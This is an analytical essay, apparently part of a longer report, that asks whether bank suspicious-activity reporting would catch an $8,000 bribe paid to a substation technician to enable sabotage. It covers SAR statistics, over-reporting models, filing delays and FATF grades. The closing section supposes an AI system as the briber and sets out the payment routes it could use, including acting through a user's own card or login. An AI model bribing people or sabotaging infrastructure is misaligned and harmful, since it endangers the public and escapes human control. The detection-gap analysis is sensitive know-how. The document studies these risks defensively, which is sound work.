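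In fiscal year 2024, FinCEN received an average of 12,870 SARs a day. At ten minutes each, reading one day's reports would take about 2,145 hours. Ten institutions filed about 45 percent of that year's total, so what investigators can learn depends in large part on the habits of a few large filers.

Agencies ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, about 13 for every SAR filed that year, but FinCEN's review does not give the share of SARs that anyone opened. The number of searches does not show that share, because one search can return nothing or hundreds of reports. Investigators also often search for a name they already have, which would not help them find a technician whom nobody suspects.

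The nearest substitute is the 5.4 percent of currency transaction reports (CTRs) from 2014–2023 that agencies opened through FinCEN's portal. This figure excludes CTRs opened through some agencies' own systems, which accounted for 96 percent of all searches in fiscal year 2025. GAO found that in 2023 agencies accessed, by either route, less than 3 percent of the CTRs filed over that decade, but the share they opened by either route over the whole decade is unknown. Neither percentage applies directly to SARs, and investigators presumably open a larger share of those because each one explains why a bank is suspicious.

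In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, among the banks that kept records, a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, compared with an average of 0.44 percent of currency transaction reports. The 4 percent is the most direct figure available on whether anyone acts on a report, but it dates from 2017, and the Bank Policy Institute was still citing it in a text written after 2020.

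The 4 percent figure may understate or overstate how often investigators act on reports. An investigator can use a SAR without contacting the bank, which would then record no follow-up. An investigator may also ask the bank for documents and then drop the matter. The institute represents banks that want lighter reporting duties, so it has an interest in showing that reports go unused. Still, law enforcement followed up on only 0.3 percent of the customers whom the institute's members had classed as high risk, and a technician with a steady salary would probably not be classed that way.

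In the Netherlands, banks and other firms report "unusual" transactions, and the financial intelligence unit decides which of them are suspicious. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *FIU Annual Review 2017* (2023), the unit received more than 360,000 reports in 2017 and declared over 40,000 transactions suspicious, about one for every nine reports. It passed all of these to the investigation, intelligence and security services. The suspicious transactions were worth almost €6.7 billion in total, or roughly €167,000 each on average, far more than the technician's bribe. The one-in-nine ratio reflects only the government unit's screening, and the review's figures do not show how many of the transactions led to an investigation.

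In fiscal year 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigations opened by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, originated from a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious activity report (SAR), so about one in ten of the division's investigations started with a SAR. This figure doesn't show what share of SARs lead to an investigation, because an agency could start every case from a SAR and still leave 99 percent of SARs unread.

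In FinCEN's survey of its users, 86 percent of the roughly 1,400 respondents reported that the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants agencies to need a warrant to search the data, objects that such surveys measure whether users value the data, not what the data achieve. The objection holds whatever one thinks about warrants, because a user who has found one useful report can answer yes, however many other reports nobody opened. FinCEN also cautions that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

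### Why banks report too much

The number of reports depends partly on how governments punish banks. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) gives the first formal analysis of this effect. In its model, a bank monitors a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how strong the bank's suspicion was, and decides how much effort to put into investigating. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

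Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is correct 90 percent of the time.

| What the bank sees | Laundering | Honest | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Looks normal | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| All transactions | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A bank that reports only what looks suspicious files 180 reports, and half of them are right. Whether it stops there depends on the fine. The bank gains from reporting a transaction if:

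chance that it is laundering × chance that the government proves it × fine > cost of reporting

Say a report costs the bank $100, and the government has a 10 percent chance of proving laundering that the bank did not report. Reporting a suspicious-looking transaction saves the bank money once the fine exceeds $2,000, because 0.5 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $100. For a normal-looking one, the fine must exceed $82,000. Any fine between these two amounts gives the government useful reports. Above $82,000, the bank protects itself by reporting all 1,000 transactions, and investigators can't tell from the reports which ones are laundering. If they had time for 100 cases, they would find about 50 launderers if the bank reported selectively, but only about 10 if it reported everything.

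Takáts mainly recommends lowering the fines. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, because reports distract investigators. His least intuitive result is that fines should fall as the harm from laundering rises. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, which already makes it riskier for a bank not to report. Raising the fine as well can push the bank into reporting everything. If Takáts is right, threatening banks with large penalties for missing a payment to an infrastructure worker could bury the one useful report under thousands of others, even though such penalties would be a natural reaction to the enormous harm sabotage can do.

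The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that in the United States, fines had risen over the previous ten years and banks were filing more reports, while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. This fits his model, but prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, tested a related model on Italian data from 2009–2012, just after Italy had given banks more discretion over what to report. They conclude that mistaken reports probably increased and that Italian bankers are likely to "cry wolf". They also conclude that banks missed fewer real cases, though they inferred this from their model and did not observe it. If they are right, over-reporting has a benefit for the technician's case, because a bank that reports on weak grounds is more likely to report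 the $8,000.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed Italian data to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This can be reconciled with Takáts, because more pressure does harm only beyond a certain point, which Italian banks may not have reached. In the example above, raising the fine from $1,000 to $3,000 improves the information because the bank starts reporting transactions that look suspicious. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which over-reporting fell and quality rose in the Netherlands, while the opposite happened in the United States.

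The model probably exaggerates how much information is lost, because it treats a report as a yes or no. A real SAR includes a written explanation, which investigators can use to separate strong suspicions from weak ones if they have time to read it. Weak reports also do little to hinder a search for a particular name. They mainly hinder investigators looking through SARs for new suspects, which is how the authorities would have to find the technician.

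A bank can file too many reports overall and still file none on a particular bribe. Takáts treats monitoring and reporting as separate tasks, each with its own cost, so a bank can report anything slightly odd among the payments it monitors and save money by not monitoring the rest. TD Bank's record is consistent with this model. The bank paid $37.5 million in penalties in 2013 and still went on to miss a great deal. It removed at least nine monitoring rules, and the Justice Department found that its limited changes almost always reduced the number of alerts, and with it the cost of reviewing them.

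### Why banks seldom learn which reports helped

Banks could file fewer useless reports if they knew which ones had helped investigators, but they seldom find out. Investigators have good reasons to keep their work secret, and a case may take years to reach court. The clearest sign a bank gets is a request for more information about a customer, and some of the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey did not record these requests. A request shows that someone was interested, but the suspicion may still be wrong.

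The government lacks good records too. In 2022 GAO called for better Justice Department statistics on the use of suspicious activity reports. Without such records, the authorities could not tell banks which reports had been useful.

In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a statement for the banking industry at a 2018 Senate hearing, Baer argued that the wrong people assess banks' controls. Law enforcement officials know whether a report helped, but bank examiners do the assessing, and they look at policies, procedures and things they can count, such as the number of alerts and SARs. Baer had an interest in less demanding examinations, but his point fits Takáts's model well, since a bank that gets credit for filing reports and no penalty for useless ones has little reason to be selective.

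FinCEN does give some feedback. In fiscal year 2024 it held 14 FinCEN Exchange meetings, where banks and investigators share information. It also gives awards to investigators who made good use of reports. The 37 cases nominated in fiscal year 2025 involved 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions. Institutions filed more than 26 million SARs and CTRs that year. Even if FinCEN told all 1,414 institutions how their reports had helped, the feedback would cover only a tiny sample of reports, which would be unrepresentative because agencies nominate their successes.

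The lack of feedback also affects the software. To improve its rules, a bank needs examples of correct and mistaken alerts, but the main outcome it can observe is whether its own reviewers filed a SAR. If reviewers routinely close alerts about salaried customers who receive one unexplained payment, the bank will tend to adjust its rules to produce fewer of them. It would have no way of knowing if one of these customers had sold access to a substation. Better feedback would help much less with bribed infrastructure workers than with common crimes such as fraud, because there are few confirmed bribery cases of this kind to learn from.

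### How long it takes

Even if every stage works, the report may come too late. Suppose the technician receives the $8,000 on 1 March and leaves the gate unlocked on 8 March. If the bank's software raises an alert on 2 March and a reviewer finds the payment suspicious the same day, the bank still has until 1 April to file its SAR. A report filed that day would arrive more than three weeks after the sabotage, and someone in government would still have to open it. The bank would not telephone law enforcement sooner, because nothing about the payment looks urgent.

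Actual delays can be much longer because the deadline does not run from the date of the payment. TD Bank left thousands of alerts uninvestigated for almost a year. Between 2018 and 2023, it also processed more than $300 million for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The bank began filing SARs on the scheme only after law enforcement contacted it in 2021, and those reports covered about 1 percent of the suspicious activity. It reported most of the rest in 2024, more than six years after the activity began.

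Filing a SAR does not stop further payments either. In October 2018, TD Bank's investigators asked to close the accounts of a brokerage firm with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity. The bank kept the accounts open without restrictions until July 2019, while filing SARs on the firm. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion.

Authorities can act much faster when someone tells them which payment to look for. Through FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, victims of online fraud and their banks ask for help recovering stolen money. In fiscal year 2025, they reported $362.6 million, and FinCEN's partners froze $182.2 million, or half of it. That share is far above the interception rates of around one percent, but the program starts with a victim who knows that the money is gone and where it went. A bribe has no such victim, because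 both the payer and the technician who accepts it want to keep it secret.

For a power company, the timing of the payment therefore matters as much as the chance that a bank reports it. If the technician is paid in full months before acting, or receives several payments for repeated favours, a SAR could reach an investigator in time to prevent some of the damage. If the money arrives a week before the sabotage, the bank would have to file long before its deadline, and an investigator would have to open the report almost at once. If the money arrives after the sabotage, even an instant report could only help find the culprit or prevent a second attack.

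## What bank reports contribute once a suspect is known

A bank's report is far more useful to an investigator who already suspects somebody. Suppose that after a month of investigation, the power company's door records lead it to suspect the technician of leaving the substation gate unlocked. By then the bank may have filed its suspicious activity report (SAR) on the $8,000. If it has, an investigator who searches FinCEN's database for the technician's name will find the report, which names the bank and shows that the money arrived a week before the sabotage.

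Defenders of the AML system can point to a large number of searches like this one.

### How often investigators use the reports

The best figures come from the criminal division of the IRS. According to the IRS (2026), its investigators searched bank reports in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal year 2025 and ran more than 3.9 million searches. The primary subject (the main person under investigation) appeared in a SAR in nearly 80 percent of investigations and in a currency transaction report (CTR) in nearly 67 percent. In investigations that involved a seizure, the primary subject appeared in at least one bank report 95.9 percent of the time (IRS, *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 2026).

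Financial investigators are unlikely to keep searching a useless database, but a search takes little effort, and many of these must be routine. The division opens roughly 2,600 investigations a year, so 3.9 million searches come to about 1,500 for each new case. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique for the Cato Institute, recounts a story from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN. Fox was delighted to learn that the FBI used FinCEN's data, until he heard that agents valued it for finding a suspect's verified name and address. The anecdote is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the system, but it shows how little a search may contribute to a case.

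The IRS also reports that cases using bank reports in fiscal years 2023–2025 had a 98 percent conviction rate and an average sentence of 42 months. It gives no conviction rate for cases without such reports, so the 98 percent does not show that the reports helped to convict anyone.

The FBI's figures are lower. According to regreport.info, 15.4 percent of its active investigations in fiscal year 2023 had direct links to SARs and CTRs. FinCEN gives no overall share for 2025, but it does give shares for several types of crime:

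| Type of FBI investigation | Linked to SARs or CTRs, 2023 | Linked to SARs or CTRs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised drug crime | 36.9% | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 33.8% | 38.8% |
| Transnational organised crime | 22.1% | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 14.8% | 15.1% |

Public corruption is the closest of these to the technician's case because it often involves bribes, although many infrastructure workers have private employers. The FBI recorded no link to a SAR or CTR in nearly three out of four corruption investigations, even though it had a suspect or at least a suspicion. Some of those suspects may have been innocent, and others may have taken favours instead of money. Even so, the result is much weaker than the 80 percent from the IRS, whose investigators specialise in crimes that leave financial records.

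Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a law enforcement agency that reasonably suspects someone of terrorism or money laundering can also have FinCEN ask financial institutions whether they have accounts or transactions for that person. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of about nine per person. If the technician had received the $8,000 in a second account unknown to the power company, a request could find it even if no bank had ever filed a SAR, but the investigator would first have to connect the unlocked gate with terrorism or money laundering.

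### Starting a case and supporting one

A bank report starts a case if it first leads an investigator to suspect the customer. It supports a case if the suspicion came from elsewhere, such as a tip-off, a victim's complaint or a door record, and the report later supplies a name, an account or a date. The difference matters for sabotage because a report that starts a case might lead someone to stop a technician before they unlock a gate, whereas a supporting report can do so only if another source raises the suspicion in time.

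Anthony writes that 11.7 percent of the IRS division's investigations in fiscal year 2025 started with a SAR and 9.2 percent with a CTR, but this misreads the data. The 11.7 percent covers bank reports of every kind, and the 9.2 percent is a share of it, as the IRS's own breakdown makes clear:

| What started the investigation | Share of cases started by a bank report or similar filing | Share of all cases |
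|---|---|---|
| SAR | 89.3% | 10.4% |
| CTR | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| Form 8300 (a business's report of a cash payment above $10,000) | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| All three | 100% | 11.7% |

The misreading makes CTRs look more than eight times as productive as they were. Anthony's best-known number, about 275 investigations, is still nearly right. He estimates from the average of earlier years that the division opened 2,631 investigations. If 11.7 percent of these started with a report, that is about 308 cases, 275 of which started with a SAR. The IRS mentions 1,710 investigations in its section on CTRs. If these are the 66.8 percent of cases with a CTR, the total was about 2,560, close to his estimate.

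The IRS opened 275 investigations, one for every 17,500 SARs that institutions filed that year. About 28 cases began with CTRs, one for every 770,000 filed. These ratios make the system look worse than it is, because the IRS is only one of the 464 agencies that can search the data, and a single case can draw on many reports. Agencies used an average of 437 reports in each of the 37 cases they nominated for FinCEN's awards in 2025.

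Anthony also divides the FBI's 5,957 arrests of people "tied to" bank reports by all 28.7 million reports filed, and gets a success rate of 0.02 percent. He calls this a generous reading because FinCEN does not say how many of the FBI's cases started with a report. But three-quarters of the 28.7 million were routine CTRs, which few people would expect to lead to an arrest.

By subtraction, about 69 percent of the IRS's investigations had a SAR on the primary subject but did not start with one, nearly seven times the share that a SAR started. Reports also appear to be shifting towards a supporting role. Anthony notes that the share of cases started by reports has fallen for four years in a row. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* puts the share of cases recommended for prosecution in which the primary subject appeared in a report at 87.3 percent for 2022–2024,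 and that share rose slightly to 88.6 percent for 2023–2025.

Anthony concludes that the government should abolish mandatory reporting and make investigators get a warrant. If reports help mainly after somebody has become a suspect, he argues, investigators could then ask a judge for the same records. This is a good argument when the investigator knows which bank to ask. Otherwise, a database that covers every bank saves a lot of time, although section 314(a) requests already partly meet that need. Banks would also have to keep the records until someone asked for them.

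SAR review teams are the most organised attempt to start cases from reports. They meet regularly in 94 federal judicial districts to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency. Over fiscal years 2023–2025 the teams seized assets worth $385.4 million, or about $128 million a year, which is less than 4 percent of the $3.6 billion that US authorities recover in an average year. This share may understate the teams' contribution, because an agency that takes over a lead may record the later seizure as its own.

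Seizure totals also vary widely between periods. Accounting Today reports that the IRS division used bank reports to seize $8.2 billion in 2022–2024, but the figure for 2023–2025 is $799 million. FinCEN calls the $799 million an average, and if it is a yearly average, the three-year total would be about $2.4 billion. Either way, most of the money disappeared from the total when 2022 dropped out of the period, presumably because that year included a few enormous seizures. A review team that stopped a bribe to a technician would add almost nothing to such a total.

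### Why 80 percent of suspects is not 80 percent of offenders

The IRS's figure of nearly 80 percent is the share of suspects it chose to investigate who had a SAR filed on them, so it is not a detection rate for criminals in general. The technician's risk depends on the share of all offenders who have a SAR filed on them, including those nobody ever investigates.

Suppose there are 10,000 offenders, and banks have filed SARs on 1,000 of them.

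| | Offenders | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| With a SAR | 1,000 | 160 |
| Without a SAR | 9,000 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 |

Of the 200 people under investigation, 160 (80 percent) have a suspicious activity report (SAR), although banks reported only 10 percent of the offenders. The percentages differ because an offender with a SAR was 36 times as likely to be investigated as one without.

More generally, let *q* be the share of offenders who have a SAR, and let *r* be how many times likelier investigators are to pursue an offender who has one. Then:

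share of suspects with a SAR = *rq* ÷ (*rq* + 1 − *q*)

If that share is 80 percent, the share of offenders with a SAR depends entirely on *r*:

| How many times likelier an investigation is with a SAR (*r*) | Share of offenders with a SAR (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 20% |
| 36 | 10% |

Nobody has published a value for *r*. SARs start few cases, but this doesn't show that *r* is close to 1, because a SAR can also influence which cases investigators choose. An investigator with ten tip-offs and time for three will probably search all ten names and pursue the ones with a SAR. The IRS would record that each case began with a tip-off. Leaving out the 10.4 percent of investigations that started with a SAR lowers the share of suspects with a SAR from 79.7 to about 77 percent, but it doesn't remove cases like these.

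Investigators also tend to find the same people banks do. Someone who steals millions over several years gives both the bank and the IRS many chances to notice, while someone who takes one payment of $8,000 gives very few. This raises *r* even if investigators never look at a SAR before they open a case.

How often suspects appear in bank reports also depends heavily on the type of crime. Between 2023 and 2025, the primary subject appeared in a bank report in 99 percent of refund fraud investigations but only 63 percent of employment tax evasion investigations, even though both are tax crimes investigated by the same agency. Because the rate varies this much within one agency, it is a poor guide to how often suspects in bribery at a power station would appear in bank reports.

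Banks may file some SARs only because of the investigation. The IRS's figures do not show when the bank filed, and a bank that receives a demand for a customer's records has a reason to review that customer again. TD Bank reported the Ponzi scheme only after law enforcement contacted it. If investigators later counted how many suspects in that scheme had a SAR, the bank would look effective even though it had not noticed anything on its own.

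Many innocent people are also named in SARs. Institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, while the IRS opened investigations into only about 2,100 people named in one. Other agencies pursued more, and some of the rest were surely guilty, but most people named in SARs are never charged. A SAR is weaker evidence against a suspect if many similar innocent people are named in one too, and neither FinCEN nor the IRS publishes how many are.

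### A good grade from FATF

The most authoritative support for the US system comes from FATF, which sets AML standards. Its evaluation (FATF 2026), published on 1 December 2026 and based on a visit that March, rated the country high or substantial, the top two grades, on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness. From 2021 to 2025, US courts convicted 6,441 individuals of money laundering under the six main federal laws, ABC Color reports, and the authorities recovered more than $18 billion. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, called the system solid, effective and in many respects a world leader.

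*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion article that quotes the evaluation at length, lists financial intelligence, law enforcement and asset recovery among the strengths FATF recognised. Financial intelligence includes the use of bank reports, so FATF's assessors evidently accepted that US agencies use them well.

FATF gave the United States the lowest grade on the remaining two measures. One concerns the supervision of businesses outside finance. Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive AML duties. The other concerns beneficial ownership, or who ultimately owns and controls a company. The United States also received the lowest grade on this measure in 2016. The ownership reporting rules now cover an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies the government originally meant to include.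 The United States has three years to carry out FATF's main recommendations and must report its progress.

The ownership gap could also make bank reports less useful. If a US company had sent the $8,000, the SAR might contain only the company's name. FATF found that US authorities can identify a company's real owners in complex investigations but lack timely access to the information. An investigator could therefore establish that the technician took the money but not learn who or what had paid it, and a second technician might already be receiving the same offer.

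A country can earn such good grades while recovering only about 1 percent of its criminal income because FATF's assessors judge how well the authorities pursue each goal and do not calculate an interception rate. The assessors come from other member countries. *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), a Legal 500 article on Canada's evaluation, explains that a substantial grade means the country has achieved a goal "to a large extent" and needs only moderate improvements. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) gave the United States the top grade on the measure that covers confiscation. That grade makes sense only if the assessors compared the country with what a good system could realistically achieve, because no country comes close to confiscating most criminal money.

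Many of the eleven goals, such as cooperation with other countries and the use of sanctions, have little to do with the chance of catching a given payment. FATF (2026) promised more emphasis on results when it described the new round of evaluations in February. But results include figures like the 6,441 convictions, which don't measure how often the authorities failed to catch someone.

ABC Color reports that the TD Bank case was among those FATF highlighted, and that the bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties. The punishment was a success for law enforcement, but one laundering network had moved more than $400 million through the bank, which did not report it on time. For someone who relies on banks to notice a payment, the years in which the bank reported too little matter more than the penalty.

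### Whether the controls deter anyone

If the controls deterred many people, they could be a good safeguard despite catching few. Unfortunately, the evidence for this is thin.

In FinCEN's survey of people who search its data, 91 percent said the information was valuable for "the detection and deterrence of illicit activity". Because the question combined the two, someone who valued the information only for detection could still say yes. Investigators also cannot easily judge deterrence, because the people they investigate are those the controls failed to deter.

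Better evidence comes from structuring, which means splitting cash to avoid a CTR. Guy Ficco, the head of the IRS's criminal division, says that criminals do this deliberately to avoid detection. They wouldn't take the trouble if they believed that nobody used the reports, so the rule affects their behaviour. However, it affects how they handle the money after they have committed the crime. A technician worried about the bank might likewise ask the briber for cash.

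The IRS's data suggest that even this effect is limited. In 89.1 percent of the investigations with a CTR, the primary subject had at least one aggregated CTR, in which the bank had added together several cash transactions from the same day. Some subjects may have tried and failed to stay below the threshold, while others may have run shops that deposit cash twice a day. The median amounts were $12,000 for deposits and $12,543 for withdrawals, so many suspects exceeded the threshold by an amount they could easily have left until the next day.

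Deterrence also depends on what the offender stands to gain. Someone who weighs only money and punishment would refuse a bribe if:

believed chance of conviction × cost of conviction > bribe

Suppose the technician considers 42 months in prison and the end of a career as bad as losing $500,000. Refusing an $8,000 bribe then makes sense if the technician thinks the chance of conviction is above 1.6 percent. For a $50,000 bribe, that threshold rises to 10 percent. A briber with enough money can therefore overcome the deterrent by offering more, and an AI system offering the bribe cannot itself be imprisoned.

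The formula uses the worker's estimate of the chance, which may be far from the true figure. Banks must keep SARs secret, so a worker cannot see how often they report payments like this. A worker who thinks a computer checks every transaction may refuse a bribe that TD Bank would never have noticed, while one who knows how few reports lead to an investigation may accept it. So publicity could deter people even when monitoring is weak, but only while they believe it.

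A convincing study of deterrence would compare places or periods in which monitoring became stricter at different times, using a measure of crime that does not depend on bank reports. Without such a study, a power company can reasonably assume that the controls deter some bribery, but it has no basis for estimating how much.

### What this means for watching workers

Bank reports confirm suspicions more often than they create them, mostly because corrupt workers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that banks file SARs on 20 percent of corrupted workers and 2 percent of honest ones. The probability that a reported worker is corrupt would then depend heavily on what the investigator already knows about that worker.

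| Situation | Chance that the worker is corrupt, before the search | If there is a SAR | If there is no SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door records narrow the suspects to ten workers, one of whom is guilty | 10% | 53% | 8% |
| Nobody is under suspicion, and one worker in 1,000 is corrupt | 0.1% | 1% | 0.08% |

The SAR makes the odds of guilt ten times higher in both situations. With ten suspects, that is enough to justify seriously investigating the one who has a SAR. When nobody is under suspicion, 99 out of 100 workers with a SAR are still honest, and few investigators would have time to look into them all.

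An empty search is weak evidence of innocence. In this example banks miss 80 percent of corrupted workers, so finding no report lowers the suspect's chance of being guilty only from 10 to 8 percent. The FBI's figures on public corruption also suggest that many people who take bribes never appear in a report. Clearing the technician because the database held nothing would therefore be a serious mistake.

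Because SARs are secret, the power company cannot search them itself. It has to notice a problem through door records, a colleague's warning or a skipped inspection, and then persuade an agency with access to run the search. The earlier the company does this, the more likely a bank report is to help prevent the damage.

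## How a payment to a corrupted worker differs from laundered money

Laundering disguises money that came from a crime, while someone who bribes a substation technician may be using legally obtained money to pay for one. The payment is corrupt only because of what the technician does in return, which no bank can see. Evidence about laundering therefore applies only in part to bribes. Some features of a bribe make it harder to notice than laundered money and others make it easier, and the net effect depends largely on how much the briber pays and how often.

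### What makes a bribe harder to notice

The most obvious difference is size. Half of the US laundering cases that end in a sentence involve losses above $526,000, whereas people with privileged access often sell it for much less. The best evidence comes from espionage, because many spies misuse access that their job gives them. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the Defense Department, used public sources to compile data on 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. She gives the earnings of 172 of them:

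| Total received | Spies who began in 1947–1989 | Spies who began in 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 34 |
| Under $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| $1,000–$9,999 | 14 | 4 |
| $10,000–$99,999 | 23 | 9 |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 11 | 3 |
| $1 million or more | 4 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 50 |

Of the 78 spies who received anything, 28 got less than $10,000 in total and 60 got less than $100,000. The 94 who received nothing are weaker evidence about bribery, because the authorities stopped 46 of them before they could hand anything over, and another 24 acted out of loyalty to a foreign country or cause and did not ask for money.

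Two recent cases in the US Navy involved similarly small sums. The Justice Department says Wenheng Zhao, a sailor at a base in California, received at least $14,866 from a Chinese intelligence officer between August 2021 and May 2023, in 14 payments averaging about $1,060. NewsNation's *Former US navy sailor sentenced to prison after spying for China* reports that Jinchao Wei, who served on the assault ship USS Essex, received more than $12,000 over 18 months. He supplied thousands of documents, including at least 30 manuals for Navy systems.

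Both men made roughly $700 a month from spying, an amount someone could earn from a weekend job. A US bank has to add related transactions together when it applies the $5,000 reporting threshold, so Zhao's payments could have qualified as a group, but only if the bank had recognised that they were related and suspicious. People in Europe have committed sabotage for small payments since 2024, so paying for physical damage need not cost much more than paying for documents.

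A bribe also takes fewer transactions. Launderers tend to move money several times to hide where it came from, and each transfer gives another bank a chance to notice. A briber can pay the technician once, and if that payment looks ordinary, banks get no later chance to detect the bribe.

A payment can look ordinary even when it finances a terrorist attack. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* (2004) estimates that the September 11 hijackers and their helpers deposited about $300,000 in the hijackers' US bank accounts, or roughly $16,000 for each of the 19 men. Gorton (2004), a member of the Commission, told a Senate committee that most of it arrived by wire transfer or as cash and travellers' cheques from overseas. The hijackers then made many small cash machine withdrawals and card transactions, as foreign students do.

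No bank filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) on the 9/11 hijackers, and the 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that, even with hindsight, none should have. This is more worrying than TD Bank's failures, because a bank that never examines its payments can start doing so, whereas the hijackers' transactions contained nothing worth reporting. The staff found that organisations that raise money for terrorists look quite different, partly because their transactions are often much larger.

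The comparison somewhat understates the chance of detecting payments to infrastructure workers. The hijackers had recently arrived and had no long record of normal income, so their banks could see only a large deposit followed by small withdrawals. If a technician has received the same salary for ten years, an $8,000 deposit is at least a change from the account's usual pattern, though most such changes are innocent.

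Nobody is likely to complain about a bribe, either, since both sides have a reason to hide it. The power company is a victim, but it may learn this only when the equipment fails, and even then it doesn't see the payment.

### What makes a bribe easier to notice

A bank has to look for launderers among all its customers, and it can't study millions of people in detail. A power company knows who can open its substations, so its list of suspects can be much shorter. In 1991 the CIA and the FBI were trying to find out who had betrayed the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. They listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost operations and picked out 29 for closer attention, few enough for two people to study in detail. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Aldrich Ames, who turned out to be the spy, was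 on every investigator's list.

The employer also knows what these people earn. Ames made less than $70,000 a year, and his take-home pay from April 1985 to November 1993 came to $336,164. By mid-1993 investigators had found $1,326,310 in income that they could not trace to his salary or any other known source, nearly four times his pay. A gap that wide is hard to miss once someone has both numbers. The comparison is much less useful for a payment of $700 a month, which could be explained by overtime, a tax refund or a lodger.

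A worker's household income can also exceed their salary. In 1988 a CIA employee reported that a colleague in the division handling Soviet operations was spending far more than his or her salary allowed. The CIA confirmed this but found that the colleague's spouse had inherited the money. An employer that compares spending with salary will keep finding such cases, because many honest workers have a spouse with money.

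Repeated payments give the bank more chances to detect them. Of the 155 spies in Herbig's study who succeeded in passing information, 117 continued for at least a year and 56 for at least five. Large totals also tend to build up slowly. In *Treason 101*, an older summary of US spy cases, only ten offenders had received $100,000 or more, usually over long periods. Outsiders who need a routine favour from a company's staff also have reason to pay repeatedly. AT&T employees who took bribes to unlock customers' phones were useful for as long as there were phones to unlock.

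Sabotage may not involve repeated payments. A spy has new documents to sell every month, but someone who wants a substation gate left open may need it only once. Looking for repeated payments is therefore more likely to catch a worker who provides continuing access, such as regular maintenance reports or passwords, than one who leaves a gate open once.

The last advantage is that a power company does not need to recover the money. The authorities have to seize money to raise the interception rate, but a company with a serious reason to doubt a technician can assign somebody else to the substation while it finds out more. That could prevent the sabotage even if the company never proves that the $8,000 was a bribe.

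This makes success easier, but it also makes it easier to treat someone unfairly. The CIA removed the employee with the wealthy spouse from sensitive operations even though the money was legitimate. The employee had also made damaging admissions in earlier polygraph (lie detector) tests, so the spending may not have been the only reason.

A worker who refuses a bribe can report it, and laundering often has no such witness. In 2020 a Tesla employee who was offered money to help attackers get into the company's computers reported the offer. No bank could have raised the alarm, because nobody had paid anything yet. A briber who approaches several workers risks being reported by each of them, and one report may be enough to warn the company.

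### An AI system as the payer

So far the payer could be anyone. An AI system has a problem that a human briber does not, since a bank must identify its customers and an AI system has no legal identity to present. It cannot open an ordinary account in its own name. It can still get access to money, but each of the usual routes involves someone or something that can give it away:

- A person could make the payment on the system's behalf. That person can refuse, become suspicious or talk to the police, and an account that receives money from a stranger and soon passes it on is a familiar warning sign to banks.
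- A company could pay. Its bank must identify someone who runs it, and a company with no obvious business has little reason to send money to a technician. However, given the weak US rules on company ownership, tracing the payment back to whoever is really behind it could take a long time.
- A stolen account would bring back the victim that bribery normally lacks, and the authorities can act quickly once a victim reports a theft. A victim who notices only at the end of the month may still be too late to protect the substation.
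- Digital currency lets the payer avoid banks, but the technician probably wants to pay bills in dollars. US exchanges that convert one into the other have anti-money-laundering duties of their own, and money from an exchange may be new to an account that has only ever received a salary.

A fifth route may be the most realistic for an agent that already works for somebody. In Krook's scenarios, a user hands over card details or a login. The agent needs no false identity because the user has already passed the checks, and the bank sees its normal customer making a payment. The person best placed to notice is the user, who gave the agent the money and can ask what it bought.

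AI agents already have money to spend on people. In February 2026 RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire humans, had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. One agent helping to run a convention noticed on its own that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

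RentAHuman has since described more ambitious uses. In its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company mentions an AI-managed laundromat and other live experiments in how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. The company has an interest in making this market sound important, and it gives no figures on how much the agents spend or how closely people supervise them.

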